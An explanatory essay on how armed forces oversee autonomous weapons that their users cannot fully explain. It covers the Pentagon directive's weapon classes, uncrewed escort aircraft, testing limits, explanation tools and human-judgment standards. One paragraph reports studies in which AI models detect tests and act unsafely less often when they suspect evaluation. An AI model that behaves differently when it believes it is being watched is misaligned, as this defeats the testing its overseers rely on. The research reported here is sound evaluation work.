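# Military Oversight of Autonomous Weapons That Commanders and Pilots Do Not Fully Understand

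## The commander, the operator and the machine

Military oversight of autonomous weapons is how armed forces keep people in charge of machines that can carry out part of an attack on their own. It determines who may authorise such a weapon, what limits that person must set, who watches the weapon in use and who answers if it strikes the wrong target. Officers have always relied on equipment they could not have built or repaired, but software now performs more of an attack than it used to. The people who rely on that software are also more often unable to tell from its workings why it produced a given result, a condition specialists call opacity.

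### Orders, law and the steps of an attack

Authority over a weapon passes down a chain of command, the line of people who relay orders down and reports up. In the United States, the chain runs from the president and the secretary of defense, through the combatant commanders (the senior officers who run operations in a region or of a particular kind), to the person at the controls. Here, the commander is the officer who authorises the machine's use and is responsible for the operator. The operator directs or watches the machine during the mission. An operator who flies an aircraft alongside the machine or controls it remotely is a pilot.

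The main American policy on these weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The military departments, such as the Department of the Air Force, are responsible for designing and testing the weapons, writing the training and certifying the operators. Combatant commanders must use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing and training. A commander in the field therefore relies on knowledge of the machine that people in another part of the organisation produced.

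In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026) writes in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command's stated purpose is to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with the technology. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by 2 December the planners had near-term deadlines to meet.

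Rules of engagement are the orders that tell forces when, where and against whom they may use force. They might require a pilot to identify an aircraft by two independent means, or to get permission from a particular headquarters, before firing. They can be stricter than the law of war, but they cannot allow what it forbids.

Three rules of that law govern the choice of targets. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

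An attack follows a series of steps that soldiers often call the kill chain: find, identify, track, decide, engage, assess. In the air, a radar finds a contact, an object that a sensor has detected but nobody has yet identified. Identification establishes whether the contact is an enemy bomber or an airliner. Tracking keeps its position up to date. Someone then decides whether to attack it, a weapon engages it, and the attackers assess what they hit and whether to fire again. Distinction depends heavily on correct identification, and proportionality applies mainly at the decision to attack. Precaution applies throughout, including the minutes after the decision, when the facts may change.

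Machines have tracked targets and done much of the engaging for decades without much controversy. The argument is about identifying targets and deciding whether to attack them, because those steps require the legal judgments.

### Three classes of weapon

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only the "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to let a person step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed.

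The semi-autonomous class is broader than its name suggests. Such a weapon may search for potential targets, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact. Only the choice of target must stay with a person. Even a missile that locks on to its target after launch can qualify if crews use it in a way that makes their chosen target the only thing its seeker is likely to find.

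Much then depends on the phrase "specific target group". The department means a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks, not a type of aircraft or model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon against "those four fighters" has therefore selected a target group, but a weapon sent against "any fighter of that model" is acting autonomously because it selects the targets itself.

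The distinction is harder to apply once the target moves. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation which reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The operator selected a group, but it no longer exists in the form the operator saw, and the software has to determine which tanks were in it.

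Scholars and journalists more often refer to a decision loop. A human is in the loop when the weapon cannot attack without that person's choice or consent, and on the loop when the weapon can attack by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody in a position to intervene. According to Just Security, "in the loop" roughly matches the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" comes closest to the operator-supervised one. "Out of the loop" then describes autonomous weapons without a supervisor.

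None of these phrases appears in the directive's definitions. For every class of weapon, the department requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a human in the loop. The class still affects which approvals a weapon needs. Senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these approvals, and neither do certain operator-supervised weapons, such as those that shoot down incoming attacks on a base or a crewed ship.

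Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the American wording the "standard view" and find much the same idea in the publications of the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. They point out that it covers missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals, and even landmines, which the Pentagon excludes from the directive by a separate clause. The United Nations group of governmental experts on these weapons has agreed on a similar definition for *lethal* autonomous weapons, with the added condition that the attack can cause loss of life. The British defence ministry once used a much narrower definition, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". This allowed it to declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The same weapon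 could therefore count as autonomous under the American definition but not the British one. Britain has since softened its definition.

The American directive may change too. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 wording remains the one to use.

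### What a weapon can do and what its owners allow

A weapon can be highly autonomous and still be fairly easy to understand. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to search for enemy radars and attack them since the early 1990s. It is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because no operator picks the particular radar. But a commander who knows which radar signals a Harpy homes in on, and where it will fly, knows roughly what it will attack.

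A more recent case is the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. It is a loitering munition, a drone that can wait in the air over an area before it dives on a target. According to Just Security, its sensors and software let it operate where jamming has cut the radio link, and it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets with no operator involved. The description of it as autonomous comes from the intelligence service of Ukraine, which Russia is attacking, so some caution is warranted. A weapon that needs an operator's consent cannot attack when jamming cuts the link, so armed forces that face jamming have a strong reason to remove that requirement.

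The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets, coordinate with one another and carry out an entire mission. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the drone finds a potential target and the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. If that is right, the Altius can operate as an autonomous weapon but is used as a semi-autonomous one.

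The Altius seems to fit two of the directive's definitions. It is an autonomous weapon because it can select and engage targets. As reportedly used, it is also a semi-autonomous weapon, because its makers and users intend it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Pentagon's rule on senior review gives more weight to intention, since it exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode in which they are meant to function autonomously. A weapon's class therefore depends partly on what its users are permitted to do with it, and permission can change faster than hardware. For this reason, the department makes combatant commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that needs senior approval without getting that approval.

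Outsiders have trouble telling what a weapon's users have permitted it to do. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, without a data link between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is supposed to conduct its precision strikes. The disagreement is about what the drone's users had set it to do that day, which cannot be determined from its technical abilities.

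### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with a pilot

The US Air Force is now building a force around this division of labour. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets designed to fly semi-autonomously, sometimes beside crewed fighters such as the F-22 and F-35. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* lists strike, reconnaissance and electronic warfare among their missions, and the first of them will mainly fight other aircraft. The two initial prototype designs are Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A.

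A person gives these aircraft their tasks. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A became the first American aircraft of this kind to fire a live air-to-air missile, an AIM-120. According to an Anduril executive quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the aircraft took off, the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage that target, and it fired as instructed. The target was simulated. Turkey and Australia had already fired missiles from comparable aircraft at real target drones.

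The person giving the tasks can also be in the air. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the cockpit, which D'Urso (2026) describes as the first test of its kind in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. A year earlier, an F-22 pilot had used a tablet to control an older drone as a stand-in. In the October test, the pilot gave high-level tactical commands to a single aircraft, and its onboard software interpreted and executed them, according to an Air Force release relayed for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk by 曾 (2026) in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*. The pilot did not steer the YFQ-44A; the software is there because a fighter pilot already has an aircraft to fly and could hardly steer another by hand.

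The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* commits the service to a rule that these aircraft will not employ weapons autonomously and that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon. In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, welcomed evidence that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". UK Defence Journal sensibly reconciles the two statements by reading them to mean that a human sets the parameters and authorises the weapon's use, and the aircraft then performs parts of the sequence automatically.

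Whether the aircraft is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how wide the pilot's parameters are, which the release does not specify. If they single out one radar track, the aircraft is clearly semi-autonomous. If they describe only a type of aircraft within a block of sky, the software is selecting the target, and the weapon is autonomous under the Pentagon's own definitions, whatever the programme calls it.

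The aircraft are close to entering service. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both designs into production and picked six companies for the mission autonomy software (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*), so an aircraft may run its missions on software from a company that did not build it. In September the service took delivery of an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. It now plans a fleet of at least 500 by 2032 and hopes to field the first before the end of the decade (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). The YFQ-42 has also fired an AIM-120 from an internal bay, in a test reported on 2 December (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

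The U.S. Air Force ordered Collaborative Combat Aircraft into production before it had worked out the basics of how crews would use them. A July exercise at Creech was meant primarily to build the "foundational tactics, techniques and procedures" for the aircraft, according to a caption in the service's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* (2026).

The programme has also had one serious accident, on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that a joint review with the Air Force attributed the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed after about six weeks, with changes to the software. This machine error was manageable because engineers could trace it to a particular calculation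 and correct it.

### The escort example

The following case is invented. It resembles the programme just described, but it is not an account of any real flight.

A pilot in a crewed fighter directs two armed uncrewed aircraft escorting it. A mission commander on the ground has authorised the flight and is responsible for the pilot. The uncrewed aircraft may fire only at targets the pilot has designated, and the pilot has not designated any. One of them breaks formation, turns towards a contact and prepares to fire. The pilot sees this on the cockpit display and orders it to abort, and it returns to formation without firing. After landing, the pilot and the commander review what happened, but nobody on the base can explain why the aircraft broke formation and prepared to fire.

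Under the Pentagon's definitions this was not an "unintended engagement", a term that covers only an actual use of force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack. The aircraft may not have acted outside its class as a semi-autonomous weapon, and the pilot could not tell from the cockpit whether it had. Such a weapon is allowed to find, track and identify potential targets by itself, and the software may have been preparing a shot to offer the pilot, unable to fire until the pilot agreed. But the missile might also have fired a few seconds later without that agreement. In that case the aircraft was acting as an autonomous weapon, and the pilot, who had expected to choose its targets, was supervising it and stepped in only just in time.

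Suppose the commander has to decide by the next morning whether the aircraft may fly again. Unlike the engineers who reviewed the April crash, the commander has no known cause to work with. The pilot knows what the display showed and how long the abort took, but perhaps not what the aircraft's testers had learned about its behaviour. The commander may have seen the test results, or a summary of them, but was not in the cockpit. What could each have known before take-off about how the aircraft might behave? What must the commander tell the pilot about the aircraft, and what must the pilot now report, given that no one was harmed? If the commander sends the aircraft up again and this time it fires, who is responsible for the result: the pilot who was watching it, the commander who authorised the flight after a warning, or the people who built, tested and approved it?

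## What it means not to understand a weapon

Nobody on the base in the escort example can explain why the uncrewed aircraft broke formation, and this could be for several different reasons. Perhaps nobody could trace how the software arrived at the manoeuvre. Perhaps the software is simple, but the manoeuvre depended on details of the flight that nobody could have known beforehand. The aircraft may have malfunctioned or encountered conditions its testers never tried. People who complain that commanders do not understand their weapons can mean any of these things, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others.

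### Four problems that people often confuse

A weapon is opaque if the person relying on it cannot tell why it produced a given output. It is unpredictable if that person cannot tell in advance what it will do in given conditions. It is unreliable if it often fails at its task even in the conditions it was designed for. Engineers call it brittle if it performs well in those conditions but fails badly when they change.

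*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, separates predictability from understandability. People want a military AI system to "do what we expect it to do" (predictability) and to do it "for intelligible reasons" (understandability). A weapon can have either quality without the other.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a huge number of numerical settings adjusted in training, not from rules a programmer wrote. Such a network can be opaque but still predictable. Suppose a navy uses one to sort ships by their outlines at a single harbour mouth in daylight, and testers have checked it there against thousands of ships. Nobody can say what the individual settings mean, but the officer on watch can predict with some confidence how the network will classify the next tanker.

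Suppose forty drones each follow three rules: stay 20 metres from the nearest neighbour, match the average heading of the drones nearby, and turn towards the strongest heat source in range. The program fits on a page, but the swarm's position in ten minutes depends on gusts of wind and on which drone detects a heat source first, because every turn changes what the neighbours do next. An operator could explain each movement afterwards but would have had little chance of predicting it.

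A weapon that people understand well can also be unreliable. Some early heat-seeking missiles chased the sun, and pilots knew why and when this would happen. Such a weapon can be brittle too. Wood (2024) notes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against missiles identify threats mainly by speed and heading. This rule is easy to understand and works well against missiles, but a friendly jet flying fast and straight towards the ship might also satisfy it.

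Holland Michel illustrates a further complication of predictability with a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. However dependable the drone is, the people who launch it cannot know exactly what it will do, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and even of a simple program that always gives the same output for the same input. For Wood, what matters is whether users can predict what a machine will do given a particular situation.

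That is a fair reply about the drone, but a weapon's user also needs to know about the situation. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, points out that the environment triggers an autonomous weapon. The user who activates it does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike. A commander who knows precisely how a weapon responds to buses therefore still has to find out whether any buses will be in the area.

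### Where the ignorance comes from

Whether a system is opaque depends partly on who is trying to understand it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a system essentially opaque to a person if that person could not possibly learn the relevant facts about it, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies his account to AI. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) similarly distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if its users lack the training to examine it, or if it has too many parts for anyone to check. It is opaque in principle if no user or developer could understand it. Wood and Rebera think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

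Learned software is therefore the most likely cause in the escort example. During training, the aircraft's software may have learned to associate certain contacts with an imminent attack, and the contact that day may have fit the pattern. Engineers cannot look this pattern up because none of them wrote it. Mechanical parts usually fail in repeatable ways, whereas AI failures can depend on context and be hard to anticipate, according to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025). The same aircraft might meet a nearly identical contact the next day and stay in formation.

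The cause could also come from the way the two escorts combine their data, since they may share what their sensors detect. If each recorded the contact at a slightly different position, one aircraft's software might have counted two contacts and turned the aircraft to face the second, which did not exist. Each aircraft would have processed its own data correctly. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether linked AI systems can be impossible to explain as a whole even if people can explain each one. The risk is greater when different companies supply the parts, as they may in the American programme.

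A software update is a more mundane possibility. Suppose the manufacturer had installed a new version three days earlier, and it started preparing shots at a longer range. The pilot's expectations, formed over months with the old version, would have been out of date. Wood and Rebera warn that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished a full review of the previous version.

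An enemy may have caused the manoeuvre deliberately. Boulanin and colleagues judged in 2020 that an intelligent adversary could easily trick autonomous systems. Machine perception has improved a great deal since then, but so have the tools for attacking it. A decoy that returns the radar echo of a bomber could draw an escort out of position and leave the pilot exposed. The software might then have worked as its designers intended, but acting on false information.

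Finally, someone else may have the explanation that the commander lacks. Software can be a black box because it is too complex for any human to understand, or because it is proprietary and only its makers can see inside, a distinction that *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. The manufacturer might recognise the manoeuvre as a feature that turns the aircraft's radar towards an unidentified contact. A classified test report that the commander has never had permission to read might describe the same behaviour. This kind of ignorance is the easiest to fix because it takes only a phone call or a better contract, without any advance in computer science.

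Engineers can often separate these explanations without understanding the network itself. They could feed the recorded sensor data into the previous version of the software and see whether the simulated aircraft stays in formation. They could then remove the data from the other escort and run the simulation again. If the manoeuvre disappears in either case, they have a strong lead. But the commander has only until morning, and the people able to run those checks may work for the manufacturer.

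### What a clean test record shows

When nobody can predict a weapon's behaviour from how it works, the main evidence about that behaviour comes from testing. This evidence can be good, but people tend to overestimate what a perfect test score proves.

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and any higher failure rate would make it smaller. When n is large, the bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

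After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The true failure rate may be far lower, even zero, but the trials cannot rule out a rate of 1% at that level of confidence. At that rate, a force that used the weapon in 500 engagements should expect about five failures and would have less than a 1% chance of getting through all 500 without one. A single failure in the 300 trials would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

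A stricter standard requires many more trials. To show with the same confidence that a weapon fails no more than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. No air force will fly that many live sorties to test one version of an aircraft's software, so most of the trials must be simulated, which costs less. Their value as evidence then depends on how closely the simulation resembles a war.

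This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. If testers devise 30 scenarios and run each ten times with small variations, they have run 300 trials. But if the software's failures depend on the scenario, they learn little more from ten runs of a scenario than from one. The effective number of trials is then closer to 30, and the bound is about 10%.

It also assumes that the field resembles the test, which for weapons is the harder condition to meet. Suppose that one contact in fifty in a real campaign is of a kind the testers never staged, such as a damaged airliner flying low with its transponder off. If the software misjudges half of those and handles everything else perfectly, it still fails in 1% of all cases. More trials with familiar contacts would never reveal the problem. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that small changes in the input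 to a learned model can produce chaotic changes in its output, and that testers cannot cover all conditions. An enemy will search for the conditions that testers missed.

Boothby adds that a system may reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons. If every hostile aircraft in the escort's trials approached from over the sea and every friendly one from over land, software that had learned only to distinguish sea from land would get a perfect score. It would then treat an airliner arriving from over the sea as an enemy. Anyone able to read the software would spot this immediately, but testers who can't read it have to think of the possibility first.

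A failure rate also depends on what the testers count as a failure. If the testers of the escort aircraft counted only missiles fired without permission, they could have recorded no failures even if it broke formation and prepared to fire a dozen times. A commander who receives a failure rate therefore needs to know what the testers counted as a failure, which software version they flew and what conditions they tried.

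A further difficulty applies only to weapons built on the large general-purpose AI models behind today's chatbots and software agents. These models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), twelve of them sorted transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, scoring between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes AI models controlling robots, the written reasoning of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sometimes included a suspicion that it was being tested. The model acted unsafely in 24% of those episodes and in 39% of the others, although across the benchmark such suspicions did not appear to affect outcomes systematically. If a model does behave better when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal how it behaves in combat.

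### What explanation tools can and cannot tell an operator

Researchers have tried to make AI systems less opaque with explainable AI, techniques that produce human-readable reasons for a system's outputs. A common tool is the heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the result. If the software labels a vehicle as a missile launcher and the heatmap highlights the shadow beside it, the operator has good reason to reject the label.

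A heatmap over the vehicle is much weaker evidence that the label is right. Wood retells Rudin's example of an image classifier given a photograph of a dog. One heatmap showed the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky, and another showed the evidence that it was a transverse flute. The two looked very similar, yet an operator who saw only the husky heatmap would have found it entirely convincing. A heatmap shows which parts of the picture mattered but not how the software interpreted them.

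Explanations in words have a similar weakness. Suppose the pilot's display had read "contact closing fast, radar signature matches hostile type". A pilot would find that persuasive because it is a reason a pilot would have for turning to face a contact. But the software might produce that sentence for any fast-approaching aircraft, even if the real cause of the turn was an error in the data from the other escort. The explanation's resemblance to human reasoning is no evidence that it describes what happened inside the machine.

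More detail would help in principle, but an operator rarely has time for it. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) identifies a basic tension between concise and accurate explanations. A pilot with a few seconds needs a concise explanation, which leaves out most of the factors behind the output, perhaps including the one that is wrong. To understand a full account, the pilot might need to be a software engineer. Wood also worries that an operator who has seen explanations accompany good results many times may come to treat them as justifications and stop checking.

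For these reasons, Wood thinks explanation tools are more valuable to designers and troubleshooters than to the people using a weapon in combat. This seems broadly right, and it fits the escort example. The tools would have done little for the pilot in the air, but they might help engineers find the cause once the aircraft is back on the ground. Still, some of the case against giving them to operators rests on predictions about how people will behave. Wood (2026) takes a more open position in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, saying that explanations might help an operator who already knows the system well or might create a false sense of security, and that only studies of real teams can settle the matter.

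### The argument from ignorance

Many people feel that there is something wrong with using force through a machine that nobody understands, however well it has performed. The thought can be set out as an argument, which has nothing to do with the logical fallacy of the same name:

1. A person may use force only with reasonable certainty about whom or what it will hit.
2. Nobody can have that certainty about a weapon without understanding how it selects its targets.
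3. Nobody understands how an opaque weapon selects its targets.
4. Therefore, nobody may use force through an opaque weapon.

The demand for reasonable certainty is hard to reject. Boulanin and colleagues derive it from the law of war, since an attacker who has no idea what a weapon will hit cannot direct it at a military objective or limit the harm to civilians. The Red Cross goes further by calling on states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons.

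The argument has two premises, that reasonable certainty requires understanding the weapon and that nobody understands an opaque weapon. Both must be true under the same meaning of "understand". If understanding a weapon means being able to trace how it turns inputs into outputs, nobody understands an opaque one, but it is not obvious that reasonable certainty requires this. If it means knowing what the weapon will attack and what it will leave alone, reasonable certainty clearly requires it, but people may have that knowledge about an opaque weapon that others have tested well.

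Article 36, a campaign group that works on weapons regulation, wants to prohibit systems that their operators cannot effectively understand. It wants commanders to know what falls within a weapon's target profile, the set of signals that will cause it to strike, including objects that nobody intends to hit. It does not expect every operator to be a programmer. Under this standard, a weapon must be predictable, but opaque software alone would not rule it out.

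### Soldiers, dogs and missiles

Anyone who keeps the stricter meaning has to explain why armed forces may rely on so many other things whose workings their users cannot trace. The most familiar example is soldiers, whom officers send to use force without being able to see how they think. Wood takes this to show that trust has never required transparency.

The comparison refutes the claim that a commander must know the mechanism, but officers have other grounds for trusting soldiers. They can question a soldier before the mission, and both know from a lifetime's experience what an ambulance or a surrendering person looks like. Boothby observes that people can usually identify, understand and learn from a human error, whereas with AI they may not find out what went wrong in time, or at all. Soldiers also make mistakes individually, while a flaw in software carried by 500 aircraft is present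 in all of them.

Working dogs resemble autonomous weapons more closely because nobody can ask a dog for its reasons. In the 2024 article, Wood describes a pet dog, Buddy, who sniffs in six different ways depending, for example, on whether he is looking for food or has already found some. Wood can tell them apart in time to act, but a stranger sees only a dog sniffing, and a written description would help little. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs behave as they do and still predict Buddy's behavior less well than his owner. Familiarity can therefore make an opaque creature predictable, at least to the person who knows it well. Wood uses this idea to model the weapon's operator as a handler.

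In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood acknowledges where the analogy with dogs fails. When armed forces network AI systems, one system's mistake can spread across many platforms, and an enemy can corrupt the training data or use electronic warfare to confuse the machine. AI systems also lack the fear and frenzy that a good handler learns to notice in a dog. Software updates are a further problem, because an aircraft updated over a weekend may not behave in the way its pilot has come to know, while a dog does not change so abruptly.

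Guided missiles, which may seem the strongest case against the argument, differ from learned systems because the pilot can rely on other people's understanding. A fighter pilot may fire one without knowing how its seeker processes a radar echo, and nobody thinks this makes the shot unlawful. The engineers can explain the seeker, and the state has reviewed the weapon. Boothby argues that commanders are entitled to assume that the systems issued to them comply with the law, provided they respect any limits the review has set. With a learned system, the engineers may not be able to explain the workings either, so the pilot has to rely mostly on a test record, with the weaknesses such records have.

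Knowing how a weapon works helps an operator predict what it will do in conditions nobody has tested. An operator who knows which signals attract a Harpy can work out that it would also attack a civilian radar with the same signal, even if no test included one. The user of an opaque network cannot make that inference and has to rely on current conditions being similar to those of the tests. This does not rule out every opaque weapon, but it is a reason against using one in conditions unlike those of its tests, and the reason is stronger the more harm a mistake could do.

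It also matters which part of the weapon is opaque. Wood gives the example of the AI pilots that beat humans in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They are almost certainly opaque, but Wood sees little risk of unwanted targets in combat between fighters. That is plausible once the fight has begun and everyone knows who the enemy is, but much less so when a contact still has to be identified. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Wood uses the case to show that people can make a terrible mistake with a system that is not inherently opaque, and attributes the mistake to failures of teamwork between people and machines. The case also shows that a contact taken for a fighter may be a civilian aircraft. The pilot can tolerate a good deal of opacity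 in the escort aircraft's software if it controls only how the aircraft turns, but not if it determines whether a contact is an airliner.

Better predictions cannot answer another version of the objection. Boulanin and colleagues argue that people who use force must be able to state their reasons to others, who can then contest them. A machine being right 99% of the time is a reason to trust it, but does not explain why a particular person deserved to be its target. This is mainly an objection to autonomy, though, because even a perfectly transparent weapon that selected its own targets would leave its user without a reason of their own for each strike. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a strict form of this view would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons that endanger people. A pilot who selects the target and can say why still has that reason even if the software that steers the aircraft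 is opaque.

### Deciding whether to use an opaque system

Wood and Rebera argue that, other things being equal, a commander should use a conventional system or have people do the work rather than deploy an opaque weapon. In their view, a person who has no idea what mistakes a system might make, or how severe they would be, ought not to deploy it. Someone who partly understands the system may deploy it as a last resort and under tight limits.

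What counts as a last resort depends on their claim that judgment is a resource people can use up. They describe a commander who faces an enemy massing aircraft and ground forces. She can handle the present threats, but she expects that a second front or sabotage in her rear would overwhelm her. Ordinary automated systems do not reduce her workload enough, and her colleagues cannot take on more. Handing part of the work, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to an opaque system may then be more responsible than making every decision herself while exhausted.

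The example shows that refusing the machine is also dangerous, since a tired human makes unforeseeable mistakes too. But Wood and Rebera conclude from it that a commander who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should end the day with almost no capacity for judgment left, and that otherwise she delegated too soon. This is an odd rule, because armed forces normally keep a reserve for events they cannot predict. People following the rule must also assess their own fatigue when fatigue makes them worst at it. Wood and Rebera partly address this by having superiors withhold opaque systems from subordinates who cannot judge their own limits, but the superiors may be just as tired.

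Wood and Rebera's minimum standard is more useful to the commander in the escort example. Before the flight, the commander could say what the aircraft was supposed to do, but it has now done something else. The commander does not need to know what every setting in its software means. But until somebody establishes whether the missile could have launched without the pilot's agreement, the commander does not know what mistakes the aircraft might make or how severe they would be. By this standard, the aircraft should stay on the ground until then.

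## How much human judgment the rules require

Wood and Rebera's minimum standard is a scholarly proposal and does not bind commanders. The commander in the escort example has to follow the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which sets a looser test. A weapon must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the phrase has been the American standard ever since.

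This standard has two rivals. The campaign group Article 36 began promoting "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many governments have since taken up the idea at the United Nations. The newest standard, "ultimate human responsibility," comes from the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced in June 2026. As usually interpreted, all three standards permit some autonomous weapons. They differ on what a person must know about the weapon and when that person must decide, and they lead to different conclusions about weapons that nobody can explain.

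### The duties in the American directive

Under the central clause of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive, weapons "will be designed to allow" people to exercise appropriate judgment. A weapon that allows this can satisfy the clause even if its users exercise no judgment when they use it. A separate clause covers the users' own duty of care.

The directive does not define "appropriate", but it attaches more concrete requirements to it. Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the chance and the consequences of failure. The glossary weakens this last requirement by defining minimising failure as reducing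 unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which still requires someone to decide what is acceptable.

A trained operator must be able to understand the controls easily. The controls should make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, and give feedback on the system's status. The escort aircraft arguably fails this requirement, because when it turned towards the contact, the display did not show whether it was preparing to fire on its own or to offer the pilot the shot.

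The military departments must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. After a weapon's first operational tests, engineers must also test changes to make sure they have not weakened a critical safety feature.

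The directive requires rigorous tests of whether a weapon's AI is robust and whether engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. It also applies the department's ethical principles for AI to the weapon's design and use. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore only partly right in reporting that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. The directive's instructions are general and do not specify how many trials testers should run or how to choose them.

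### No human in the loop

The directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. It does not require a human in the loop, although people often say it does, and the approval procedure would have no purpose if a person had to consent to every attack.

The directive also does not require a person to watch every autonomous weapon. Operator-supervised weapons are only one kind, and others can go through the same review. The department's AI principles do call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but a weapon might satisfy them with an automatic cut-off, or with a switch that works only while the radio link holds.

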